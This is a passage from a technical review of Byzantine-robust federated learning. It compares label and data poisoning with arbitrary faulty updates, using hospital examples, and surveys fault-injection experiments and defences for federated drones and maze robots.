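Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, propose a method for cross-silo federations in which the server uses each client's loss as well as its gradient. In each round the server computes a trial model and sends it to the clients, which return their losses and gradients at that model. The server then shifts weight towards clients whose gradients reduce the reported losses, capping every weight and setting some to zero. Unlike a rule that removes suspects and weights everyone else equally, this can give a non-faulty hospital more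 weight when the others lack its kind of patient. The method needs a second exchange of messages in each round. It is guaranteed to reach only a model near the optimum, and this requires $2f+2\le n$ and a limit on the length of updates. Larger batches reduce the error from sampling noise, but not the error from differences between clients.

A server with trustworthy data of its own can tolerate more faulty clients, because it can use those data to judge which of the two groups of clients is right. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server keeps a small vetted dataset and computes a reference direction from it in each round. The more a client's update departs from that direction, the further the method turns it towards the reference. The convergence proof relaxes the usual limit on the share of faulty clients,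 and it covers clients that take several local steps and join only some rounds. The method depends heavily on the vetted data. If they came from general hospitals, it would also turn the cancer centre's update towards the patterns in general hospitals' data.

Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, avoid that problem by checking each client's updates against its own data. Their method is meant for hospitals that follow the rules but may suffer hardware or software errors, especially in rural areas with unreliable computers. Before training starts, each hospital sends a small sample of its records, 1–3% in the experiments, to a protected area of the server's processor that even the server's administrator cannot read. In every round, a program there uses the sample to compute an expected update and rejects the hospital's real update if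 the two differ too much. An unusual case mix doesn't count against a hospital, because its update is never compared with those of other hospitals. The convergence proof allows any number of faulty clients, even a majority, but it applies only to losses with a single, well-defined minimum, which excludes neural networks.

The proof also assumes that the samples are correct. If a hospital had swapped two diagnosis codes before training began, its sample would contain the same swap, and the expected update would match the wrong one. However, such a hospital can only send updates computed from its false records, while a Byzantine client can send anything. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that Byzantine failures damage a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does.

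## What theory says about poisoned data compared with arbitrary updates

A hospital with swapped diagnosis codes still runs the training program correctly, so its update must be the gradient of some dataset. Model poisoning doesn't have that limit, which is why *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) ranks it as the stronger attack. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports an argument that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until they do little harm. Whether this is right depends on the loss function, the aggregation rule, and whether one measures error on the training data or on new data.

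### How far bad data can push an update

Softmax regression is a standard classifier that gives each class $k$ a probability $p_k$. For a record with features $a$ and label $b$, the gradient for the parameters of class $k$ is

$$\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{b=k\}\big)\,a ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ is 1 if $k$ is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Across all classes, the factors in front of $a$ add up to at most 2 in absolute value. It follows, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, showed, that the whole gradient is at most twice as long as $a$, whatever the label. A wrong label turns the gradient in a wrong direction but cannot make it longer than this. A hospital with every label wrong has the same ceiling as a hospital with every label right.

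Peng and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured the gradients of poisoned clients while training two small networks, and these also stayed within limits.

A broken sensor differs slightly because it changes the features rather than the label. If a camera stores pixel values from 0 to 255, even a broken one cannot make $a$ arbitrarily long. But a model that predicts a number by minimising squared error has a gradient proportional to the difference between the prediction and the recorded value. If a fault turns a recorded distance of 10 metres into 10,000, the gradient grows with it, and it has no upper bound unless the engineer adds a range check.

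### When poisoned data can do as much as any update

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the restriction to real datasets sometimes gives no protection at all. Their result concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps a model $\theta_n$ of its own and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

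$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \lambda \sum_{n} \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_n$ is client $n$'s data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the clients' models and the shared model attract each other. The client doesn't report the gradient of its loss. It reports $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$, which grows with the distance between the two models, and with suitable data a client can send its own model as far away as it likes.

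The proof turns an arbitrary attack into a dataset in two steps. It assumes that an attacker who may send any gradient can bring the shared model to some target, and that the gradients it sends converge. The first step shows that some fixed local model would produce the limiting gradient. In the second, the attacker makes up many inputs, labels them with this local model and trains as normal. Training recovers the local model from the labels, and the shared model ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

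For example, suppose nine clients have so much data that their local models stay near 1. The shared model is the mean of the local models, so the tenth client can bring it to 0 with a local model at −9. The client can produce that local model by labelling its records with a model whose parameter is −9.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested data poisoning on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that held 6,000 images each. An attacker with 2,000 fabricated images, 3.3% of the honest total, made the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on through 9. Those images had pixel values that no real image could have, but an attack with valid pixel values also worked, although it needed far more images. In linear regression, a single fabricated record is enough, but it has to be so extreme that a simple outlier check would catch it.

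The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The losses must be convex, and a client with enough data must end up with the model that its data describe, whatever the others do. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition if the loss adds up over records, so that a client with more records pulls harder.
- Deep networks generally do not meet it, since swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, and the data therefore single out no one set of parameters. An attack on the last layer alone can still work if the other layers are fixed.
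- The attack must converge. The attacker may react to what others send, but the theorem does not cover an attack whose gradients never settle down.

Belgoumri and colleagues describe the two kinds of attack as equivalent without mentioning these conditions. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* interprets the result much more narrowly, as covering only servers that combine gradients without a robust rule. This reading fits the proof better, because the server in the proof simply adds up the gradients.

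Even where the theorem holds, equivalent attacks need not be equally dangerous. If the penalty is $\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$ instead of its square, no client can pull with a force above $\lambda$, and in the digit test the attack through gradients failed. The theorem also has little bearing on accidents, because it requires someone to choose a target and label thousands of records to match, which a faulty scanner does not do.

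Because the attacks are equivalent, Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply impossibility results for Byzantine clients to poisoned ones. If $F$ of $N$ clients have poisoned data, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the average of the healthy clients' models will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between any two of those models. With two poisoned clients in ten, this limit is a quarter of that largest distance.

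### A cancer centre among nine general hospitals

When all clients train one ordinary model, the ceiling on the update still applies, and it can change which aggregation rule works best. The nine general hospitals and the cancer centre again serve as an example, all with equal numbers of scans. At each general hospital, 8 scans in 100 show a certain kind of shadow, of which 2 are tumours and 6 are old scars. At the cancer centre, 60 scans in 100 show it, and all 60 are tumours.

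Suppose the model has one parameter, which determines the probability $p$ that such a shadow is a tumour. With the usual logistic loss, a client's update is proportional to its share of tumours minus $p$ times its share of shadows, which is $0.02-0.08p$ at a general hospital and $0.60-0.60p$ at the cancer centre. Training stops when the combined update is zero. The table compares the resulting $p$ with the value that the healthy hospitals' records support.

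| Fault | Healthy records | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% | 25% |
| One general hospital swaps its labels | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One general hospital has the worst possible data: a shadow on every scan, all labelled harmless | 61% | 34% | 25% |
| One general hospital sends −100 every round | 61% | Falls towards 0% | 25% |
| The cancer centre swaps its labels | 25% | 14% | 25% |

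The median is 25% in every row because at least eight hospitals agree on that value. Even with no fault, the median ignores the hospital that holds 60 of every 78 tumours. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing would not help in that case, because the general hospitals would still supply the middle value.

The mean copes well with one general hospital's swapped labels, because that hospital has few shadows to mislabel. The worst dataset does real damage, but much less than an arbitrary update. The last row is the median's best case, in which the unusual hospital is also the faulty one. (The 25% there is right only for the general hospitals' patients. The theory leaves a faulty client's patients out of the target.)

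### Why the mean can beat robust rules

Peng and colleagues proved that the mean's advantage is not peculiar to such small examples. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned clients. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between a healthy client's gradient and the healthy average, and $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average. The proof assumes a smooth loss and limited sampling noise, and clients use momentum. However long training runs, the guarantee leaves a squared gradient of the order of

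$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the mean} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

where $\rho$ is now a coefficient that measures how far the rule's result can lie from the healthy average. Heterogeneity thus enters the bound for robust rules directly, while the mean's bound depends on how much damage the poisoned data can do.

The comparison favours the mean when $A$ is no larger than about $\xi$. Peng and colleagues showed that this holds for softmax regression if every healthy client has examples of only one class, no two healthy clients share a class, and all clients' features are similar in size. No method that treats clients alike can then beat $\delta^2\xi^2$ by more than a constant factor, and the mean achieves it.

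The trimmed mean's bound is larger than the mean's by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$. Ignoring constants, that is 1.6 times the mean's bound when one client in ten is poisoned and 25 times when four in ten are. This comparison omits a further factor in the underlying lemma, which can be as large as the number of healthy clients. For centred clipping, the bound is of order $\delta\xi^2$, which is ten times the mean's when one client in ten is poisoned.

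The mean has no breakdown point under label poisoning, because its error stays bounded even when most clients are poisoned. However, the bound can be too large to be useful. If nine in ten hospitals mislabel their data, the bound is $0.81A^2$.

The proof for the trimmed mean shows that its error can come from discarding healthy values, even when no poisoned value remains. With one faulty client in ten, the server drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter and averages the other eight. If one of the dropped values is poisoned, the other came from a healthy client, and the result can be off by an eighth of that client's distance from the healthy average. Other rules, such as Bulyan, discard more. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small hospital federations, describes how Bulyan first selects $n-2f$ updates with Krum and then drops another $2f$ values per parameter.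 With ten hospitals and $f=1$, it averages six values, so it always loses at least three healthy ones.

Mixing updates before applying the robust rule reduces the problem, but only under certain conditions. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), nearest-neighbour mixing can improve a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ when the faulty share is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth.

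Peng and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with nine healthy clients and one poisoned client that relabelled digit $b$ as $9-b$. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread over the clients and how many labels the poisoned client changed. Besides centred clipping and the trimmed mean, they tried FABA, which repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned. The table gives the percentage of test images that the model classified correctly.

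| Spread of digits | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Extremely uneven | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Extremely uneven | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Extremely uneven | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

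With extremely uneven data, the trimmed mean did worse without any poisoning than the mean did with all of one client's labels flipped. In the second row, however, the mean finished 11 points behind FABA and LFighter, so the paper's title overstates the case. The mean is the better choice when healthy clients differ about as much from each other as the poisoned client differs from them. In a federation of similar hospitals, the healthy clients may differ far less than that.

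*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) shows that the advantage also holds without a server, when clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, as a group of robots might. It also stresses that label poisoning is far from the worst kind of data poisoning, since the attacker leaves the features unchanged.

### Training error and error on new data

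If an attacker may choose the features and the loss has no ceiling, the mean loses its guarantee and robust rules come back into their own. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether a defence against arbitrary updates is then excessive for clients that can only corrupt their data. They found that it is not. With $f$ poisoned clients in $n$, no method can guarantee a training loss closer to the optimum than the order of

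$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} ,$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the healthy clients' average squared disagreement and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. A trimmed mean with momentum achieves the same order even against Byzantine clients, provided that the faulty share stays clear of one half. The error floor described earlier therefore needs no impossible updates. It arises as soon as a few clients hold data that might be either unusual or false.

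This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues. When a small share of clients is poisoned, their bound for the trimmed mean also has the best possible order. The mean improves on it only by a constant factor, and only when the poisoned gradients are bounded.

The 2024 paper also compares one thoroughly corrupted hospital with a little corruption everywhere. If $f$ of $n$ clients have entirely poisoned data and every other client has $b$ bad records among its $m$, the best achievable error is of the order of

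$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right) ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one record to the next within a client. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that full corruption of a tenth of the clients is worse than corruption of a tenth of everyone's records when clients' data differ. By their own formula, this requires $\zeta^2$ to be larger than $\sigma^2$, meaning that hospitals differ more than patients within a hospital do. Many federations will not meet that condition.

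All of this concerns how well the model fits the healthy clients' training records. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* uses stability to explain why Byzantine clients harm performance on new data more than clients with poisoned data do. Stability is measured by the largest change in the model's loss on any example when one healthy training record is replaced. An unstable method depends too much on individual records, so it can perform much worse on new patients than it did in training.

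A robust rule can be unstable because it chooses which gradients to leave out. Suppose three hospitals with 100 records each send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and the server averages the closest pair. It averages 0 and 0.99 to get 0.495. Now suppose one record at the first hospital is replaced, so that its gradient becomes −0.01. The closest pair is then −0.01 and −1, and the result is −0.505. Replacing one record has reversed the direction of the step. The same change would have moved the plain mean by about 0.003.

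A poisoned client can create such a near-tie, but its gradient has a ceiling and it must fix its data in advance. A Byzantine client can send longer vectors and can also watch the other clients and change its behaviour when a single record changes. For convex losses and a rule that averages the $n-f$ most consistent gradients, poisoning adds an instability of order $f/(n-f)$. Byzantine clients add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once they make up a third of the total. In a worst-case example, the ratio of the two errors on new data grows like

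$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}} .$$

With 15 clients, this is 2 when five are faulty and 3 when seven are. The proof doesn't cover faulty shares below one third, so with ten hospitals it applies only when at least four are faulty. In simulations with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack was worse than data poisoning for every number of faulty clients from one to seven, but it is not known whether the gap below one third is more than a constant factor.

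A server could defend against arbitrary updates by requiring each hospital to prove that it computed its update from records it had committed to beforehand. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital do this without revealing the records. A Byzantine client could then corrupt its update only by committing to false records, so the server would still need an aggregation rule that tolerates them.

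### Random faults and shared faults

These bounds take the number of faulty clients as given. In a fleet, that number depends heavily on whether the faults have a common cause.

Suppose that every car's update contains a random error with standard deviation $s$, and that any two cars' errors have correlation $r$. The error of the mean over $N$ cars then has the variance

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

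If the errors are independent ($r=0$), 100 cars reduce the standard deviation to $0.1s$. If the correlation is only 0.1, the standard deviation is $0.33s$ with 100 cars and $0.32s$ with 5,000, so adding cars beyond the first hundred barely reduces it further.

Independent errors cancel only if they also average out to zero. If clerks at all ten hospitals in the example above mislabel a random tenth of the shadows, the mean settles at 57% instead of 59%, and a thousand hospitals with the same error rate would give the same result. Averaging also doesn't help much against a flipped exponent bit, since an error of $10^{38}$ remains enormous after division by 5,000.

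A firmware bug that makes range sensors read 30 centimetres short pushes the updates from all affected cars in the same direction. If 5% of the fleet has the bug, the mean shifts by 5% of the resulting error, regardless of fleet size. The median limits the shift to about 0.07 standard deviations of the healthy updates (if these follow a bell curve), but a larger fleet doesn't reduce that either. In the bounds above, doubling the fleet with the same share of faulty cars doubles both $f$ and $n$, so the floor doesn't change.

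Shared faults can also take a federation past the breakdown point. If each of ten robots has a 5% chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that at least five are faulty at once is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten run the same firmware and the 5% is the chance that a release contains a serious bug, the chance rises to 1 in 20, even though the average number of faulty robots is the same. After a bad release, the median returns the faulty value, and any unaffected robot becomes the outlier.

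Federated learning has such a common cause because every client runs the same training program. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that any such system must define how clients read and preprocess raw data, and that a bug in that step can drastically change what they learn. Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together, and concludes that engineers should measure diversity instead of assuming it.

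The same distinction applies to clients that stop responding. In simulations for *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026), independent failures mainly reduced the number of participants. When devices with similar availability failed together, whole groups of classes disappeared from training. This effect was strongest where each device held examples of only one class.

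## Fault-injection experiments on drones and robots

The proofs so far take a faulty client's messages as given. They don't show how a failing memory chip or a broken motor changes those messages, or how quickly a robot that is still learning recovers. Engineers study this with fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce an error into a working system, let the system keep running, and compare the outcome with an undisturbed run. They have done this on federated drones and robots almost entirely in simulation, where they can choose the location, timing and size of a fault and repeat it a thousand times.

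### What one flipped bit does to a model

Experiments usually simulate memory errors with the random bit-flip model, in which software inverts randomly chosen bits of the stored numbers. The model leaves out the physical cause of the flips, such as radiation or a dip in voltage. Its main setting is the bit error rate, the share of bits that flip.

The harm depends heavily on the number format. Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, in which each bit has a constant value. The table compares three 16-bit formats, each with one sign bit.

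| Integer bits | Fraction bits | Value of the top integer bit | Value of the last fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 8 | 64 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 5 | 512 | 0.03 |

Most parameters of a neural network lie close to zero. A parameter of 0.25, for example, has only one 1 bit in all three formats, and if that bit flips to 0, the parameter changes by only 0.25. If the top integer bit flips from 0 to 1, the parameter jumps to 8.25 in the first format and to 512.25 in the last. Averaging the parameter with those of three healthy drones would still leave an error of 2 in the first format and 128 in the last.

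*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) tested all three formats on simulated drones. The format with 10 integer bits was the most vulnerable because it covers a wider range of values than the model needs. In a separate test with robots in mazes, bit flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0.

In 32-bit floating point, only a flip of the top exponent bit produces values as large as the $1.7\times10^{38}$ in the first section. A model with a million parameters has 32 million bits, and one in 32 is a top exponent bit. At a bit error rate of one in a million, about 32 bits flip, including on average one top exponent bit.

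Designers of ordinary computers aim for fewer than one error in $10^{15}$ bits. Wan and colleagues point out that the rate can exceed one in a hundred in modern memory run at low voltage or over a poor wireless link. At one in a hundred, 15% of 16-bit parameters contain at least one wrong bit. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips, prevents most memory errors, so *ReaLM* (2025), a study of hardware errors in language models, leaves them out. Wan and colleagues include them because error correction uses power and chip area that a small drone can hardly spare. Their results therefore matter mainly for devices without error correction.

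Encryption removes the tolerance to bit flips that neural networks normally have. *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (2025) compares an ordinary image classifier with one that computes on encrypted data. After a single bit flip, the ordinary classifier was still about 90% accurate, while the encrypted one did no better than guessing. One wrong bit in an encrypted number spreads through the whole computation. The test covered models that were already trained, but a server that adds up encrypted updates might face the same problem.

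### Robots that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a robot follows a policy, usually a neural network that chooses an action from the sensor readings. The robot receives a numerical reward for the outcome and adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. In federated reinforcement learning, several robots learn this way in their own surroundings and send the server their policy parameters or gradients, but no recordings.

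A drone gathers its training data by flying with the current policy, so a fault in the policy can also damage the data the drone trains on next. A hospital's scans, by contrast, stay the same whatever happens to the model. If a flipped bit makes the drone veer left, the next batch of data will consist largely of crashes into obstacles on that side. These crashes also help repair the policy, because they earn low rewards and training then makes the actions that caused them less likely.

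### Twelve maze robots and four drones

Wan and colleagues describe their experiments as the first analysis of hardware faults in federated reinforcement learning. The smaller experiment uses 12 simulated robots in mazes of 10 by 10 cells. Each robot sees only the four neighbouring cells. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, 0.1 for moving closer to the goal and −0.1 for moving further away. The researchers repeated each fault injection 1,000 times and measured how often the robots reached their goals.

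The larger experiment used four drones in a realistic 3D simulator. Each drone used its front camera's image to choose among 25 movements and tried to avoid obstacles for as long as possible, so performance was measured by how far it flew before a collision. The drones started with a trained policy and fine-tuned it together. Wan and colleagues flipped bits in one random step and repeated each case 100 times.

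Late faults did the most damage in both experiments. At low error rates, a fault early in training had no effect, because the robots had time to relearn what they had lost. To test this explanation, the researchers flipped bits in the 900th episode of the maze training and let it continue. The success rate always climbed back above 96%, provided that training went on for long enough. The danger of a late fault is therefore mostly that training ends before the repair does. (Very low error rates sometimes even raised the success rate slightly. Wan and colleagues suspect that a little noise keeps the policy from fitting its training mazes too closely.)

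Faults at the server hurt more than faults at a client, and the aggregation rule shows why. The server sends each of the $n$ clients its own mixture,

$$\theta_i^{+} = \alpha\,\theta_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j ,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for client $i$'s parameters and $\alpha$ moves towards $1/n$ during training, which turns the mixture into the plain mean. Suppose that one of four drones has an error of 8 in one parameter and that $\alpha=0.4$. That drone gets back an error of 3.2, and each of the others receives 1.6. These still add up to 8, so the server has only spread the damage, and further training has to remove it. If the same error arises in what the server sends to everyone, all four drones start the next round with an error of 8.

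Federations of six drones withstood faults better than federations of four or two, and a drone or maze robot that trained alone did worse than a federation with a faulty server. However, this comparison does not separate resistance to faults from the general benefit of training in more environments. A policy trained on more situations is better even without faults, and Wan and colleagues compare the final scores instead of the losses that the faults caused. As a sign of a better policy, they report its standard deviation, which measures how clearly it separates good actions from bad ones. This was 0.255 for a single maze robot, 0.405 for four, 0.472 for eight and 0.504 for twelve.

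Communicating less often made faults at a client more harmful and faults at the server less harmful. When the drones doubled or tripled the interval between exchanges after the 2,000th episode, a faulty drone received corrections less often, and a faulty server had fewer chances to pass its errors on. Tripling the interval also cut total communication by 23.3%.

When a fault occurs after training, its duration matters most. A bit flip that affected only one of a maze robot's actions was almost harmless, because the next actions could correct the mistake. But a bit flip in the memory that holds the policy affected every later action and lowered the success rate.

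### Checkpoints, range checks and spare processors

Since server faults do the most harm, Wan and colleagues propose protecting mainly the server during training. The server saves a checkpoint, a copy of the shared parameters, every five exchanges. It also monitors each client's reward and raises an alarm if the reward falls by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row (200 for the drones). If only one client's reward has dropped, that client receives the server's checkpoint. If more than half have dropped, the server returns to its last checkpoint. With this protection, the maze robots' success rate stayed above 96%, and the drones flew more than 712 metres before a collision, close to their performance without faults.

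The maze robots exchange parameters after every episode, so the server saves about ten checkpoints during the 50 episodes it takes to raise an alarm. If it kept only the newest, it would restore parameters saved after the fault. It has to keep older copies, or stop saving as soon as rewards begin to fall. The rule for locating a fault could also misclassify a faulty firmware release as a server fault if the release lowered the reward of most drones, and a rollback would not fix the firmware.

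For trained policies, Wan and colleagues use a range check. Before deployment, the software records the smallest and largest parameter in each layer and widens this range by 10%. During operation, it skips any calculation that involves a parameter outside the widened range. If a layer's parameters range from −0.8 to 0.8, the limits are −0.88 and 0.88. A bit flip that turns 0.25 into 8.25 triggers the check, but one that turns 0.25 into 0.75 does not.

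Under injected faults, the range check raised the maze robots' success rate by a factor of up to 3.3 and the drones' flight distance by a factor of 1.4. The protection added less than 2.7% to the running time.

The traditional alternative is triple redundancy, in which three copies of the hardware do the same calculation and vote on the result. The extra hardware adds weight and draws power, so the drone flies slower and covers less distance. Compared with the lower-overhead scheme, triple redundancy reduced the safe flight distance by 9.3% on the simulator's standard drone and by 87.8% on the DJI Spark, a small consumer model. Both figures come from a mathematical model of drone performance and were not checked in flight.

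### Errors that never stop

Longer training can only lead to recovery if the fault ends. *MulBERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2024) studies drones whose memory makes errors all the time because their processors run below the rated voltage to save energy. On one drone the researchers measured, the processor used only 5% of the power and the rotors used 95%. But lowering the voltage also keeps the processor cooler, so it needs a smaller heat sink. This makes the drone lighter, so it flies faster and uses less energy to finish its mission.

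If every drone in the swarm runs at low voltage throughout, the shared policy doesn't converge. If they all run at full voltage, it converges, but the processors get too hot for their small heat sinks. The proposed solution is to let the drones take turns at full voltage. They also train first with injected bit flips and then with the errors their own chips make.

Errors in real chips are less random than the bit-flip model assumes. *BERRY* (2023), an earlier study of single drones, used error patterns from real memory chips, including some with errors lined up in columns. Training with bit errors worked across these patterns. At 77% of the lowest rated voltage, where 0.025% of bits were wrong, the drone used 15.6% less energy per flight and could complete 18.5% more missions.

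### Filtering out faulty gradients

A checkpoint helps after a fault has done damage. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead presents FedPG-BR, a method meant to keep faulty gradients out of the shared policy. It tolerates arbitrary behaviour from fewer than half of the clients, and the faulty clients can change from round to round.

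The filter assumes that every healthy gradient lies within $\sigma$ of the true one, so any two healthy gradients are at most $2\sigma$ apart. The server first selects the gradients that have more than half of all gradients within $2\sigma$ of them. It averages these, takes the gradient closest to the average as the centre, and discards every gradient more than $2\sigma$ from the centre. Fan and colleagues show that all healthy gradients pass, and that a faulty one can pass only if it lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.

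In practice the server tries a stricter threshold first. Each client averages its gradient over $B$ episodes, which brings the healthy gradients closer together, so with high probability they differ by no more than

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{B}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. For ten clients with 1,000 episodes each and $\delta=0.00002$, the threshold falls from $2\sigma$ to about $0.33\sigma$. If too few gradients pass, the server returns to $2\sigma$.

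To bring the squared gradient below $\epsilon$, each client needs a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}} + a^{4/3}\right) ,$$

where $a$ is the share of faulty clients. Ignoring constants, each of ten healthy robots needs 22% of the episodes that a robot would need alone. If three of the ten are faulty, the figure rises to 42%. With 1,000 robots and the same faulty share it is still 21%, because the second term doesn't shrink as the fleet grows.

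Unlike the bounds for hospitals, this bound has no error floor, so enough episodes can make the error arbitrarily small. This is because Fan and colleagues assume that every robot works in a copy of the same environment, so healthy robots disagree only by chance. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. The method also needs a trustworthy server that can run its own episodes, but Wan and colleagues found that the server is the part most sensitive to faults.

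Fan and colleagues tested the filter on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making a two-legged figure run. Three of the ten clients were faulty, in one of three ways:

- Some sent random noise instead of a gradient.
- Others ignored the policy and acted at random, as a robot with a hardware failure might.
- The rest multiplied their correct gradient by −2.5. Three such clients outweigh seven healthy ones, since $7-3\times2.5=-0.5$, so the plain mean points slightly backwards.

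On the running task, all three faults made two unfiltered methods with ten clients perform worse than a single client alone. Random actions stopped them from learning at all, probably because a client with this fault computes its gradient as if the policy had chosen the actions. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, an action $u$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $(u-m)/s^2$. With $s=0.1$, a typical action lies 0.1 from the mean and gives a value of 10, while a random action at a distance of 1 gives 100. As the healthy robots learn, $s$ shrinks and the random actions have a larger effect on the gradient.

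With the filter, the federation learned about as well as one with ten healthy clients. Its performance dropped only slightly when the faulty clients' gradients were chosen to fall just inside the filter's limit.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed a cleverer attack that did defeat FedPG-BR. Its malicious updates turn the combined gradient in a wrong direction without making it conspicuously large. With nine malicious clients out of 30, the attack cut FedPG-BR's score on the pole-balancing task from 500 to 101.4. The paper's defense restored the score to 500 by dividing the clients into five groups, training a separate policy in each, and having the five policies vote on every action. The proof covers at most two malicious clients when there are five groups, so the result with nine is purely experimental. A broken robot is unlikely to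 produce such carefully aimed updates.

Later theory has relaxed some of Fan and colleagues' assumptions. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the need for a central server. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) extends fault tolerance to Q-learning, in which robots estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation, and tolerates faults in fewer than half of the clients. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) aims for similar protection with very few messages.

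### A robot with a broken motor

In FedPG-BR's tests, all the healthy robots had the same task. In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) put eight simulated wheeled robots in different surroundings. Each robot had to reach a goal in a walled square of 5 by 5 metres, using only distance readings from a laser scanner and information about its own speed and the goal's position. Four robots trained in an empty square, two among randomly placed pillars and two in a regular grid of pillars. To imitate a failed drive motor, the researchers replaced one grid robot's actions with random ones during training. The table gives the average success rate (%) in five test environments.

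| Aggregation method | All robots healthy | One robot defective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (FedAvg) | 68.7 | 55.0 |
| Weights by reward | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Weights by growth in reward since the last round (FGRL) | 56.3 | 36.9 |
| Equal weights, with a penalty on changes in behaviour (FedKL) | 66.9 | 60.8 |
| Equal weights, with a penalty on changes in parameters (FedProx) | 67.6 | 64.7 |
| Weights by improvement and difficulty (FedDIA) | 75.5 | 75.6 |

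With equal weights, one defective robot in eight lowered the federation's success rate by almost 14 percentage points. The rate hardly changed in the empty square but fell from 61.4% to 33.6% in the grid, because the defective robot was one of only two that trained there. The two penalties reduced the loss. They are meant to keep healthy robots from adapting too much to their own surroundings, but they also restrain a robot that is learning the wrong things.

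FedDIA, the method that Tun and colleagues propose, measures what each robot has to offer. Before training, a robot tests the shared policy in its own surroundings for 200 episodes, and afterwards it tests its new policy in the same way. The server scales the improvement and the difficulty of the surroundings to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{improvement}\times(1+\text{difficulty}), \qquad \text{weight} \propto e^{\text{score}} .$$

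A robot that hasn't improved scores 0, which limits its weight to about 10%, compared with 12.5% under equal weights. The weight can fall to around 2% if all the other robots score highly. FedDIA therefore never excludes a defective robot completely, yet the success rate held up.

The evidence is limited to three training runs per method. Weighting by reward performed nine points better with the defective robot than without it, which is puzzling. Giving that robot less weight can explain why the method beat FedAvg, but not why it performed better with the fault. FedDIA also depends on the robots' own reports, so a robot that overstated its improvement would gain influence.

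### Sensor faults and physical robots

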